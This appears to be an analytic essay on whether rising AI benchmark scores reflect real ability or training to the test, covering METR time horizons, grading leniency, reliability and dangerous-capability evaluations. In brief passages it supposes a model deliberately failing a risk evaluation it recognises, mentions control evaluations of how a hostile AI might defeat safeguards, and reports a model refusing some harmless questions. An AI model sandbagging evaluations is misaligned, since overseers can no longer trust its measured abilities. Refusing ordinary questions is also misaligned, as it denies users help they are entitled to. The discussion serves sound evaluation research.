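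One weakness in Anthropic's models also counts slightly against the idea that the company was training for METR's chart. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all the tasks in METR's first suite that take people two to four hours, though there were only six, mostly capture-the-flag contests. The author suspects that Anthropic had avoided training on cybersecurity for safety reasons, and thought that Opus 4.5 was still weak on tasks of this length nine months after METR published the chart. Anthropic was working on defensive security by then, so safety may not be the reason. But a company trying to climb the chart would have had good reason to start with those tasks.

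Claude Mythos Preview is evidence about the last row of the table, because its hacking skill reportedly came from general training, not from training on security tasks. If so, a dangerous ability can grow very quickly as a by-product of skills that customers pay for. GPT-5.5-Cyber is harder to interpret, because OpenAI did work on its security skills and may have done so for customers, for a public ranking, or for both.

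The history of coding tests doesn't show whether developers keep training for a skill after its test falls out of use. Other developers continued to compete on coding after OpenAI told them to abandon SWE-bench Verified, but they could still report scores on SWE-bench Pro and later FrontierCode. A skill that lost its only prominent test without a replacement would be a better comparison.

Researchers could also run an experiment in which they write tests of two equally valuable skills, publish one test chosen at random, and measure new models on both skills for several years. Each measurement would need fresh questions, because a model that had only learned the published ones would otherwise appear to have gained the skill. The experiment would also need many pairs of tests, because demand for one skill in a pair might happen to rise faster. Developers' dated training plans and data orders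 could provide an answer sooner, but companies have little reason to release them.

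## Whether rising scores show ability or training to the test

A developer that trains a model for a test may still end up with a better model. Practice on security exercises, for example, can teach a model skills that it will also use on a customer's network. How much of a rising score is real ability therefore depends on how the score rose and whether the model also got better at work outside the test, which even full knowledge of the developer's aims would not settle.

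### How a score can rise

| Source of the rise | Example | Does it carry over to other work? |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised answers | Models reproduced repairs from SWE-bench Verified | No |
| Practice on similar tasks | A developer trains a model on exercises like METR's | Yes for similar work, less for anything else |
| A better scaffold or more computing per attempt | GPT-4 scored anywhere from 2.7% to 28.3% on SWE-bench Lite, depending on the scaffold | Yes, for users with the same tools and budget |
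| Choosing the best run or the most flattering test | A developer reports the best of several effort settings | No |
| General improvement | A model gets better at noticing and correcting its mistakes | Yes |

Reporting only the best run usually adds little to a score. If five settings are equally good and each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1 point, the best of the five will be about 1.2 points too high on average. Choosing which tests to report can matter more. Anthropic gave METR the scores of Mythos 5.2 on 212 benchmarks, while the launch table published the same day had fourteen rows.

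Practice is the hardest source of rising scores to judge, because it produces real skill but how widely that skill applies is uncertain. Developers use reinforcement learning for much of this training, and it works best when a program can check the answer. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is hard to define or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. If practice explains much of the recent progress, models should have improved most on work that a program can grade. METR's November results fit that pattern, since leading models could finish a week of checkable work but designed no evaluation that METR's staff found useful.

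### Scores on questions the models had not seen

The cleanest check for memorisation is to write new questions that match the old ones. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They hired people to write about 1,200 problems resembling those in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and matched the two sets for difficulty. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, and those more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to have larger gaps. The leading models of the time showed almost no gap, so they could do school mathematics, but the GSM8K scores of some weaker models overstated their ability.

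Comparing scores on public and private tasks is less conclusive for harder tests. In Scale AI's first results for SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5 solved 23.3% of the public tasks but 14.9% of those from companies' private code. Contamination could explain some of that difference, but the private code may also be harder to repair.

Google has since provided a check on the newest models, though unintentionally. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) set 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They finished writing the questions in July and published about a fifth of them in November, after the release of the models they tested, so other developers had no public copy to train on.

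Claude Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers in 12.2% of its attempts at these questions, and Fable 5.2 in 5.9%. Memorisation can hardly explain that improvement, and neither can the way Kelly and colleagues chose the questions. They tested a group of models and kept only questions that at least one of them had failed. This makes models outside the group look better by comparison, but both Fable models were outside it. Anthropic may have trained Fable 5.2 on similar picture puzzles, so practice could still explain the improvement.

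### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

A test can also overstate ability if its grader accepts work that a person would reject. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written repairs and said whether they would accept each one.

Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human repairs that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. METR treated 68% as a perfect score and scaled the models' results accordingly. After that adjustment, the models' scores were still about 24 points lower than under automatic grading, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests.

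Those models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the size of the gap may have changed. The gap also overstates the models' weakness, because they had one attempt, whereas a human contributor whose repair is rejected gets comments and tries again. METR found that scores from maintainers were also rising, by 9.6 points a year less than the automatic ones, though it considered that estimate shaky. The evidence that automatic grading exaggerated the models' ability thus seems much stronger than the evidence that it exaggerated their rate of improvement.

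In an earlier and smaller METR study from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic tests on 38% of 18 real programming tasks, but none of its solutions was ready to use without changes. Common faults included missing documentation and too few tests, which matter to a maintainer but do not stop the code from running.

### Gains on unrelated tests

A model's scores on different tests are closely related. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) analysed dozens of models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, and found that a single underlying factor explained about 80% of the variation. If developers raised each score separately by training for each test, a model's result on one test would be a poor predictor of its results on others.

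Simultaneous gains on several popular tests are weaker evidence of general ability than they seem. Larger models learn more skills, but they also memorise more, including test answers, and a company that trains hard for one popular test probably trains for the others too. Simultaneous gains on very different or unpublished tests are more convincing. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the score on the Remote Labor Index more than doubled, while errors on Google's unpublished questions halved. The restricted Mythos versions of the same models also gained about 15 points on CyScenarioBench. Training aimed at any one of these tests would be unlikely to produce all three gains.

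Benchmarks agree less on how rival models rank. Fable 5.2 is 17 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on Humanity's Last Exam and about 20 points ahead on the Remote Labor Index, but GPT-6 Astra makes about half as many errors as Fable 5.2 on Google's easy questions. Each company seems to have added its own strengths to a broad improvement that they share, so the apparent winner can depend on which benchmarks a launch table includes.

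### OpenAI's record of delegated work

Companies' own records avoid some of these problems, because nobody wrote the tasks as a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents perform on work that the company's researchers hand to them. A task counts as a success only if the agent completes it without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these results:

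| Estimated human time | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents seemed to become much more useful in seven months, but OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks changed. That could overstate the improvement if researchers got better at choosing what to delegate, or understate it if they trusted the agents more and gave them harder work.

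Agents' success depended more on the kind of task than on its length. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. A single average for "research tasks" would mislead a manager deciding whether to delegate either job.

OpenAI's researchers evidently find the agents valuable. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to leading agents. The choice was hypothetical. In interviews, employees also criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas OpenAI sampled from the work behind GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's Codex agent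 had helped produce important insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Naam's comparison with the time horizon

In September, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) gave a sceptic's view of AI that rapidly improves itself. The OpenAI figures gave sceptics new material. In November, Naam compared company data with time horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

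Naam also gives larger ratios. The best model on September 1 had an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply that the companies' internal horizons are only about 12 and 9 minutes. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because Naam matched them to the models that the companies were using. The larger ratios partly compare one company's agents with a stronger model.

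METR's curve gives a rough check on Naam's figure of 12 minutes. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of the two bands are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. In October the log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), were −0.16 at the first midpoint and −0.62 at the second, a drop of 0.46 for a doubling of task length. Extending that line gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. Naam's figure is plausible, though both it and the 16-minute estimate depend on extending a trend well beyond the two bands.

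The same calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. The 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months. METR's November chart has a doubling time of 3.6 months, so OpenAI's own work shows somewhat slower but broadly similar progress. The 80% horizon barely moved. Naam likewise found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts had implied. Whether company data contradict METR's trend therefore depends heavily on the success rate used.

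### Whether the comparison is fair

Human time probably means different things in the two datasets. METR times skilled people who are new to a task, whereas estimates for OpenAI's work presumably assume a researcher who already knows the company's code. On METR's software, outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers. A job that OpenAI counts as 12 minutes might take an hour or more by METR's measure. This difference alone could explain much of a 33-fold gap.

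Some delegated tasks may also be impossible for any agent to finish alone, because the request is unclear or someone has to approve a purchase. Naam addresses this objection in an addendum, along with objections that the Epoch index is a poor measure and that Anthropic may be far ahead of its rivals. Impossible tasks matter most at high success rates. If 15% of tasks at every length were impossible, October's success rates on the remaining tasks would be 54% and 41%, and the 80% horizon would rise from about 16 minutes to 33. This correction is large, but it narrows the gap by only a factor of two.

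These two adjustments could remove most of the gap, though nobody has measured either for OpenAI's tasks. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that training to the test inflated METR's scores. It is better evidence against forecasts that treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job a company can give an agent. Real jobs come with unclear instructions and require knowledge of earlier decisions, and an agent that cannot handle these will not replace a researcher, however well it does on self-contained tasks.

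Choosing 80% is reasonable too, since few people would delegate work that fails half the time. Marcus similarly argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos is very good at coding compared with earlier models, but that 50% is a low bar and there are no data at 95% or 99%. A horizon also doesn't show which tasks a model fails. *How to game the METR plot* recovered the trend using only each model's overall accuracy and the lengths of the tasks, so the chart would look much the same if a model failed short tasks and solved long ones.

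### What one-try averages hide

Humanity's First Exam measures reliability directly, on questions where people would expect a leading model to be right every time. Its questions come in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names, order or layout but keep the same logic. Kelly and colleagues had 18 models answer every question six times.

The strictest score, family pass^4, is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each of a family's four questions four times. It is calculated from six attempts at each question. If all six are correct, any four drawn at random will be correct, so the chance for that question is 1. If one of the six is wrong, the chance falls to 5/15, or one-third. The family's score is the product of the chances for its four questions, so a model that makes one error in 24 attempts averages 96%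 per attempt on that family but has a strict score of 33%.

| Model | Right on one try | Same question right four times | Whole family right 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models averaged about 97% on one try and 85.8% on the strict score. Opus 5.5 is less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra in the first column but 29 points behind in the last. Some of this shortfall comes from safeguards that led Opus 5.5 to refuse 1.6% of these harmless questions. Counting those refusals as correct would raise its strict score to 67.4%.

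GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.9% of the questions correctly at least once in four tries and 97.5% correctly in all four, so inconsistency between tries explains very little of its shortfall. It mostly failed the same few questions on every try. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall on the strict score came from questions a model got wrong every time, and the other half from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

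Kelly and colleagues' main measure doesn't separate occasional errors from questions the model always gets wrong. They subtract the strict score from the chance that at least one of the 16 answers is right, and call the difference a reliability gap. But a model that always solved one question in a family and always failed the other three would have the largest possible gap while being perfectly predictable. The distinction matters to someone deploying the model because asking again can help only with occasional errors.

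Errors in visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects, account for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra computing does little to reduce these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at low instead of high effort, its strict score on mathematical and rule-following questions fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its score on vision questions fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. A developer that raises its scores by using more computing for reasoning will therefore greatly improve some kinds of work and barely change others.

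At least one earlier model had to get each question wrong for it to be included, so the exam is better at showing where models are weak than how often they fail in ordinary use. Four people working without tools tried each original question, and only questions that at least three of them solved were kept. Their accuracy on these was 90.8%. Someone with an independent 90.8% chance on each question would get all four questions in a family right only 68% of the time, even with one try at each. Kelly and colleagues did not test people on the variants or on repeated attempts, so the exam cannot show whether models are less reliable than people.

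Small error rates matter when an agent has to complete many steps. If a job has 50 steps, each with an independent 2% chance of an error that the agent does not notice, the agent will finish the job correctly only 36% of the time. Better error correction would raise that figure without changing the one-step score, which is one reason a short test can miss progress as well as weakness.

### How much of the gain is real

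Most of the rise in scores since 2024 appears to reflect real improvement, at least in coding and other work whose results a program can check. OpenAI's agents now complete twice the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that they did in March, and no benchmark maker designed those tasks. The models' ability at a given moment is much less certain than their improvement, because flawed tests, lenient graders and practice can each shift a score by more than the lead advertised at launch.

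The evidence is thinnest for AI's ability to speed up AI research, the ability that worries METR most. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to The Rundown AI, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The assessment was not a controlled experiment, and heavier training on well-defined tasks would also produce faster gains on them.

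The Rundown AI also reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August, up from less than 1% in February. That figure relies partly on Claude's ratings. METR saw better evidence inside the company, but Anthropic redacted most of it to avoid helping its competitors. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and METR says that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers remain very uncertain about what it means.

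## Whether the suites still warn once developers train for them

Training a model for a risk evaluation weakens a high score as evidence of danger more than it weakens a low score as evidence of safety. The model may pass the test without having the dangerous ability it is meant to measure, but if it fails even after practice, it probably lacks that ability, so a low score can still be reassuring.

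### What a pass and a fail are worth

An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose an assessor believes, before testing, that 10% of new models have some dangerous ability. At first, 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones pass the test. After developers start training for the test, those shares rise to 95% and 60%. The table shows the results for 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous.

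| | Before developers train for the test | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 90 | 95 |
| Safe models that pass | 90 | 540 |
| **Chance that a model that passes is dangerous** | 50% | 15% |
| Dangerous models that fail | 10 | 5 |
| Safe models that fail | 810 | 360 |
| **Chance that a model that fails is dangerous** | 1.2% | 1.4% |

A pass used to raise the assessor's estimate that a model is dangerous from 10% to 50%, but now raises it only to 15%. A fail still lowers it to a little over 1%. By Bayes' rule, each result multiplies the odds of danger by the rate at which dangerous models produce that result divided by the rate at which safe models do. For a pass, this ratio has dropped from 9 (0.90/0.10) to about 1.6 (0.95/0.60). For a fail, it has only risen from 1/9 to 1/8.

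Fails also drop from 820 to 365, so fewer models get the reassurance. A company that adds safeguards after every pass would now restrict 540 safe models instead of 90, giving its staff more reason to ignore the warning.

In cybersecurity, practice can teach the skill itself, so the example's assumption that practice changes scores but not the danger is doubtful. If the training also raised the share of dangerous models from 10% to 30%, a model that passed would have a 40% chance of being dangerous, and one that failed would have about a 5% chance. A failing score would then be noticeably less reassuring, because more of the models taking the test would be dangerous.

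Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, seem to hold the opposite view. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), they argue that a success proves a model can do at least that much, while a failure is weak evidence that it can't. But a success proves only that the model can do the task in the test, so the assessor still has to judge whether it could also cause the harm.

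Training on multiple-choice questions about viruses can produce many safe models that pass the quiz, so a high score becomes much weaker evidence of danger. Training weakens the evidence far less when the test is a break-in on a realistic, defended network, because practice on such break-ins mostly produces models that can break into networks.

### When a low score stops reassuring

Barnett and Thiergart's doubts about low scores are well founded when elicitation is poor. They cite CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one common type of memory error. With a new scaffold from the Naptime project, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% in several. In the invented example, if poor tools had made half of the dangerous models fail before developers trained for the test, instead of a tenth, a model that failed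 would then have had a 5.8% chance of being dangerous, almost five times the original figure.

A model that recognises a risk evaluation might also fail it deliberately, in which case its low score would be no evidence about its ability.

A low score also cannot rule out a danger that the evaluators never considered. Barnett and Thiergart describe a language model also trained on genetic data, which might identify biological threats that human experts miss. A test built around the experts' list of threats would not detect that ability.

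Low scores are even less reliable as a guide to future models. Safety frameworks often assume that a simpler ability will appear before the dangerous one, so testing for the simpler one gives developers time to prepare. Barnett and Thiergart object that the dangerous ability may follow before the next round of testing, or that one advance may produce both abilities together. A better scaffold could produce both without any new training.

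They are more optimistic about the misuse of an existing model. A low score can be good evidence in that case if the evaluators are better than any likely attacker at drawing out the model's abilities. Evaluators can gain that advantage by testing versions without safety training or by training the model for the dangerous task. They lose much of it if someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or the developer publishes them, because attackers can then use the same methods.

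### Why saturation is a separate failure

A test can stop providing a warning even if nobody trains for it, because general progress eventually lets every new model pass. A pass may still prove that a model has the ability, but it can't show how far the model is past the threshold. This matters because safety frameworks also have higher thresholds. OpenAI's, for example, has a Critical level above High, and a test that every High model passes gives no warning that one of them is approaching Critical.

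OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports results on a test of 350 unpublished questions about what went wrong in virology experiments, on which people average 40%. ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and runs code for its user, scored higher, but so did every other model OpenAI compared, including the much older GPT-4o. Beating the human average therefore couldn't distinguish a model that OpenAI was about to treat as dangerous from one it had released without special biological safeguards.

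Replacing a saturated test with a harder one makes the trend more difficult to follow. When OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT agent, it had recently changed its capture-the-flag tasks, and models scored roughly 30–50% lower on the new set. It therefore retested its earlier models o3 and o4-mini. Otherwise ChatGPT agent could have looked less capable of hacking than its predecessors just because the tasks had changed.

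Saturation also removes a common argument for releasing a model. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan of METR explains that AI labs implicitly relied on low scores as evidence of safety, since a model that fails a biology quiz is unlikely to help make a weapon. In September 2024, two months after the biology test LAB-Bench was released, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on the test's questions about correcting laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access. Transformer also lists GPQA among the tests that Anthropic and OpenAI used to assess biological ability.

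A high score on such a quiz doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, but the developer needs another reason to call it safe. It can argue that its safeguards would prevent harm, but then it has to test them. In a control evaluation, for example, people devise strategies that a hostile AI might use to defeat the safeguards, and researchers check whether the model could carry them out. Chan considered such tests rudimentary and said the industry was "not at all" ready to depend on them.

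### How closely hazard tests follow general ability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) helps explain why hazard tests saturate along with ordinary ones. It examines whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything distinct from general ability, and uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting an improvement in general ability as an improvement in safety.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score.

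Next they ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They scored every safety benchmark so that a higher number meant a safer model. A correlation of 100% means more capable models always score as safer, and −100% means they always score as less safe.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
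| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| GPQA | Science questions for oversight research | 77.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, chemistry | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −81.1% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −86.0% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −87.5% |

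The ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so GPQA correlated more closely with general ability than a typical capability benchmark did with another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied largely measured general ability. A company could raise its score on these just by training a larger model.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computers. Its correlations with general ability are negative only because each correct answer counts against safety. With the sign reversed, they are as strong as any in the table. A developer that never trains for such a test should therefore still expect each better model to answer more questions correctly, and an assessor who already knows a model's general ability will learn little more from the test.

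Ren and colleagues considered hazard tests unlikely to be used for safetywashing because models look worse on them as they become more capable. This reasoning holds as long as developers present the results as measures of danger. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic presented high cyber scores as achievements, so more capable models look better on those tests.

The correlations may exaggerate how well general ability predicts danger among leading models. The 26 models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of early 2024, and a very small model will do badly on almost any test. Two leading models with similar general ability can still differ in a particular skill, as Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did in developing exploits. Hazard tests are most useful for finding such differences, but WMDP's multiple-choice questions may be too simple to show them.

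### How developers decided that models were near a threshold

Anthropic first used its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. They include separate models, called classifiers, that block dangerous exchanges about biological weapons, and stronger security against theft of the model's weights. A model reaches the relevant capability threshold if it can significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

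According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided to apply these protections to its next most advanced model before it knew whether the model would need them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had shown some improvement on biological tasks, and Anthropic wanted to practise using the safeguards before they were needed. Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some of the tests, and some outside experts who probed it for dangerous behaviour found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it was still evaluating whether the model had crossed the threshold that would require the safeguards.

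The decision was therefore precautionary, although scores contributed to it. Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, improved less on the same tests, and Anthropic judged from those results that it was not close to the threshold and did not need the stronger protections. Because Opus 4 scored higher, Anthropic could not say that it was safe without those protections, although the scores did not prove that it was dangerous.

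OpenAI made a similar judgement in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as its first model with High capability in biology and chemistry. A model reaches High if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, and the results were mixed.

| Test | ChatGPT agent's result |
|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | No better than earlier models, but above the human average |
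| Correcting errors in laboratory protocols | Best of the models tested, but below the median expert's 42% |
| Practical laboratory knowledge | Above 63%, a score that beats most experts, but below the experts' consensus score of 80% |
| Ten very hard biology questions that depend on finding obscure research | 4 correct, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3 |

Seven biosecurity experts also spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse dangerous requests. Their average rating of its success at the tasks they tried was about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. They thought that it could greatly help graduate students who had laboratory experience, but that beginners would still need practical skills. It also made mistakes that could set someone with some experience back by months.

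OpenAI did not base its decision on any single score. It reasoned that its earlier models were already close to High, and that several improvements that each looked minor could together carry a model across the threshold. This is a sensible way to handle gradual progress, but the decision is hard for an outsider to check because OpenAI did not specify how much accumulated improvement was enough.

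OpenAI relied more on scores when it rated the same product below High in cybersecurity. ChatGPT agent did about as well as o3 on the capture-the-flag tasks, and neither could complete OpenAI's main simulated attack unaided. OpenAI cautioned that a better scaffold could substantially raise these results, so the rating holds only if OpenAI elicited the model's abilities well enough.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model, it called the model very capable in cybersecurity but still below the High threshold, which it expected its models to reach soon. In February 2026 it treated the next version, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High. As in biology, it did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

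Fortune (2026) quotes Sam Altman calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". Altman's wording presented a precautionary rating as a level the model had reached, and made the rating part of the launch news. The rating also had practical effects. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and used automated monitors to send high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2.

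Anthropic had an even harder decision to make that month about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. The model had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomous work. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. From this it argued that the risk of the model automating research in any field was very low.

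Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In a review published in May, METR (2026) did not think that Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion, and criticised the survey's sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. Even if all 16 respondents had agreed, up to about 17% of similar employees could have disagreed, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/16)). Asking more people would reduce that uncertainty, but not the risk that they all misjudge the model in the same way.

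### Trials, simulated networks and surveys

Trials with people can measure danger more directly than a quiz. Researchers compare people who use a model with people who don't, and the difference in their results is the model's contribution. Training on quiz questions will raise that contribution only if it makes the model more helpful.

Such trials get harder to run as people come to depend on AI. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that its new experiment on software developers no longer reliably measured how much AI speeds them up. More developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered. When a developer ran several agents at once, METR could not reliably measure how long each task took.

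METR thought the measured benefit was probably too low because some developers were missing. Suppose half of all developers work twice as fast with AI and refuse to work without it, while the other half work only 20% faster. A trial that can recruit only from the second half will measure a gain of 20%.

A simulated network needs no volunteers, and a well-designed one can show how close a failing model came to succeeding. OpenAI's main test network for ChatGPT agent imitates a small online shop, and the attacker's goal is sensitive data in cloud storage. The model gets the goal alone, with a rough plan, or with part of the code needed for the attack. OpenAI also records whether the model reaches intermediate steps, such as discovering the shop's web server.

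In July 2025 no OpenAI model could complete the attack without help or with only the plan, but o3, o4-mini and ChatGPT agent could do it with the code. That suggests they could carry out an attack but not yet work one out, which a single failing result would not have shown. If a later model succeeded with only the plan, OpenAI would have a warning before any model succeeded without help. But simulated networks can saturate too, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview had completed one private simulation from start to finish.

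Surveys are cheaper and can cover real work, but they depend on people's impressions. Participants in a survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and its speed by 3. They estimated that the multiplier for value was 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier studies in which people had overestimated how much AI helped them. The rise over the year is probably more reliable than either figure, since a constant tendency to exaggerate would affect both.

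### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

By mid-2026, Anthropic had a threshold based on the pace of AI progress rather than on any particular test. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes two conditions from the July version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects its models improving twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research. The second is that the acceleration plausibly comes from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

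A threshold of this kind can't saturate as a pass mark can, because a rate of progress has no maximum, but somebody has to estimate the rate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, its central estimate was just below twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the speed-up might plausibly have passed twofold overall.

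METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. No available method could distinguish that from 2, so Anthropic had to judge whether to report the threshold as crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the early-warning threshold already.

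METR published this review on November 5 together with its larger study of Anthropic, in which it estimated that models were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

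The estimate comes from an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. A combined index is less vulnerable to saturation than a single test, because newer benchmarks can still distinguish between models after older ones saturate. But it still has the problems of its components, and METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated.

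Other reasonable analysis choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration and make 1.9 too high. Alternatively, its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are, which would give less reason to doubt 1.9.

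*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. According to Bot Mutiny, AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

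Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Anthropic had said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's confidence interval includes 2, so the published measurement supports Cotra's conclusion but does not prove it.

Cotra also estimated how much AI must be helping individual researchers. Suppose models improve at a rate c + s, where c comes from more computing power and s from better methods. If the total doubles while c stays the same, s must rise to c + 2s, which is 2 + c/s times its old value. That is 2.5 to 3 times if c is between s/2 and s, which matches Cotra's estimate. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra used a range of 2 to 3.

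Research takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on methods grows with the square root of labour, so making it 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra then raised the estimate to about 10 times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

Anthropic employees informally report a gain of about 12 times. The agreement with Cotra's figure is encouraging but weak, since that figure depends on several uncertain assumptions and self-reports of productivity have misled researchers before.

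Outsiders could hardly have seen the acceleration in launch tables. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of public models alone fit a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress. The faster trend becomes clear only when the scores of unreleased models are included. Anthropic's own estimates had also been rising, from at least 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 system card to about 1.7 in a later one.

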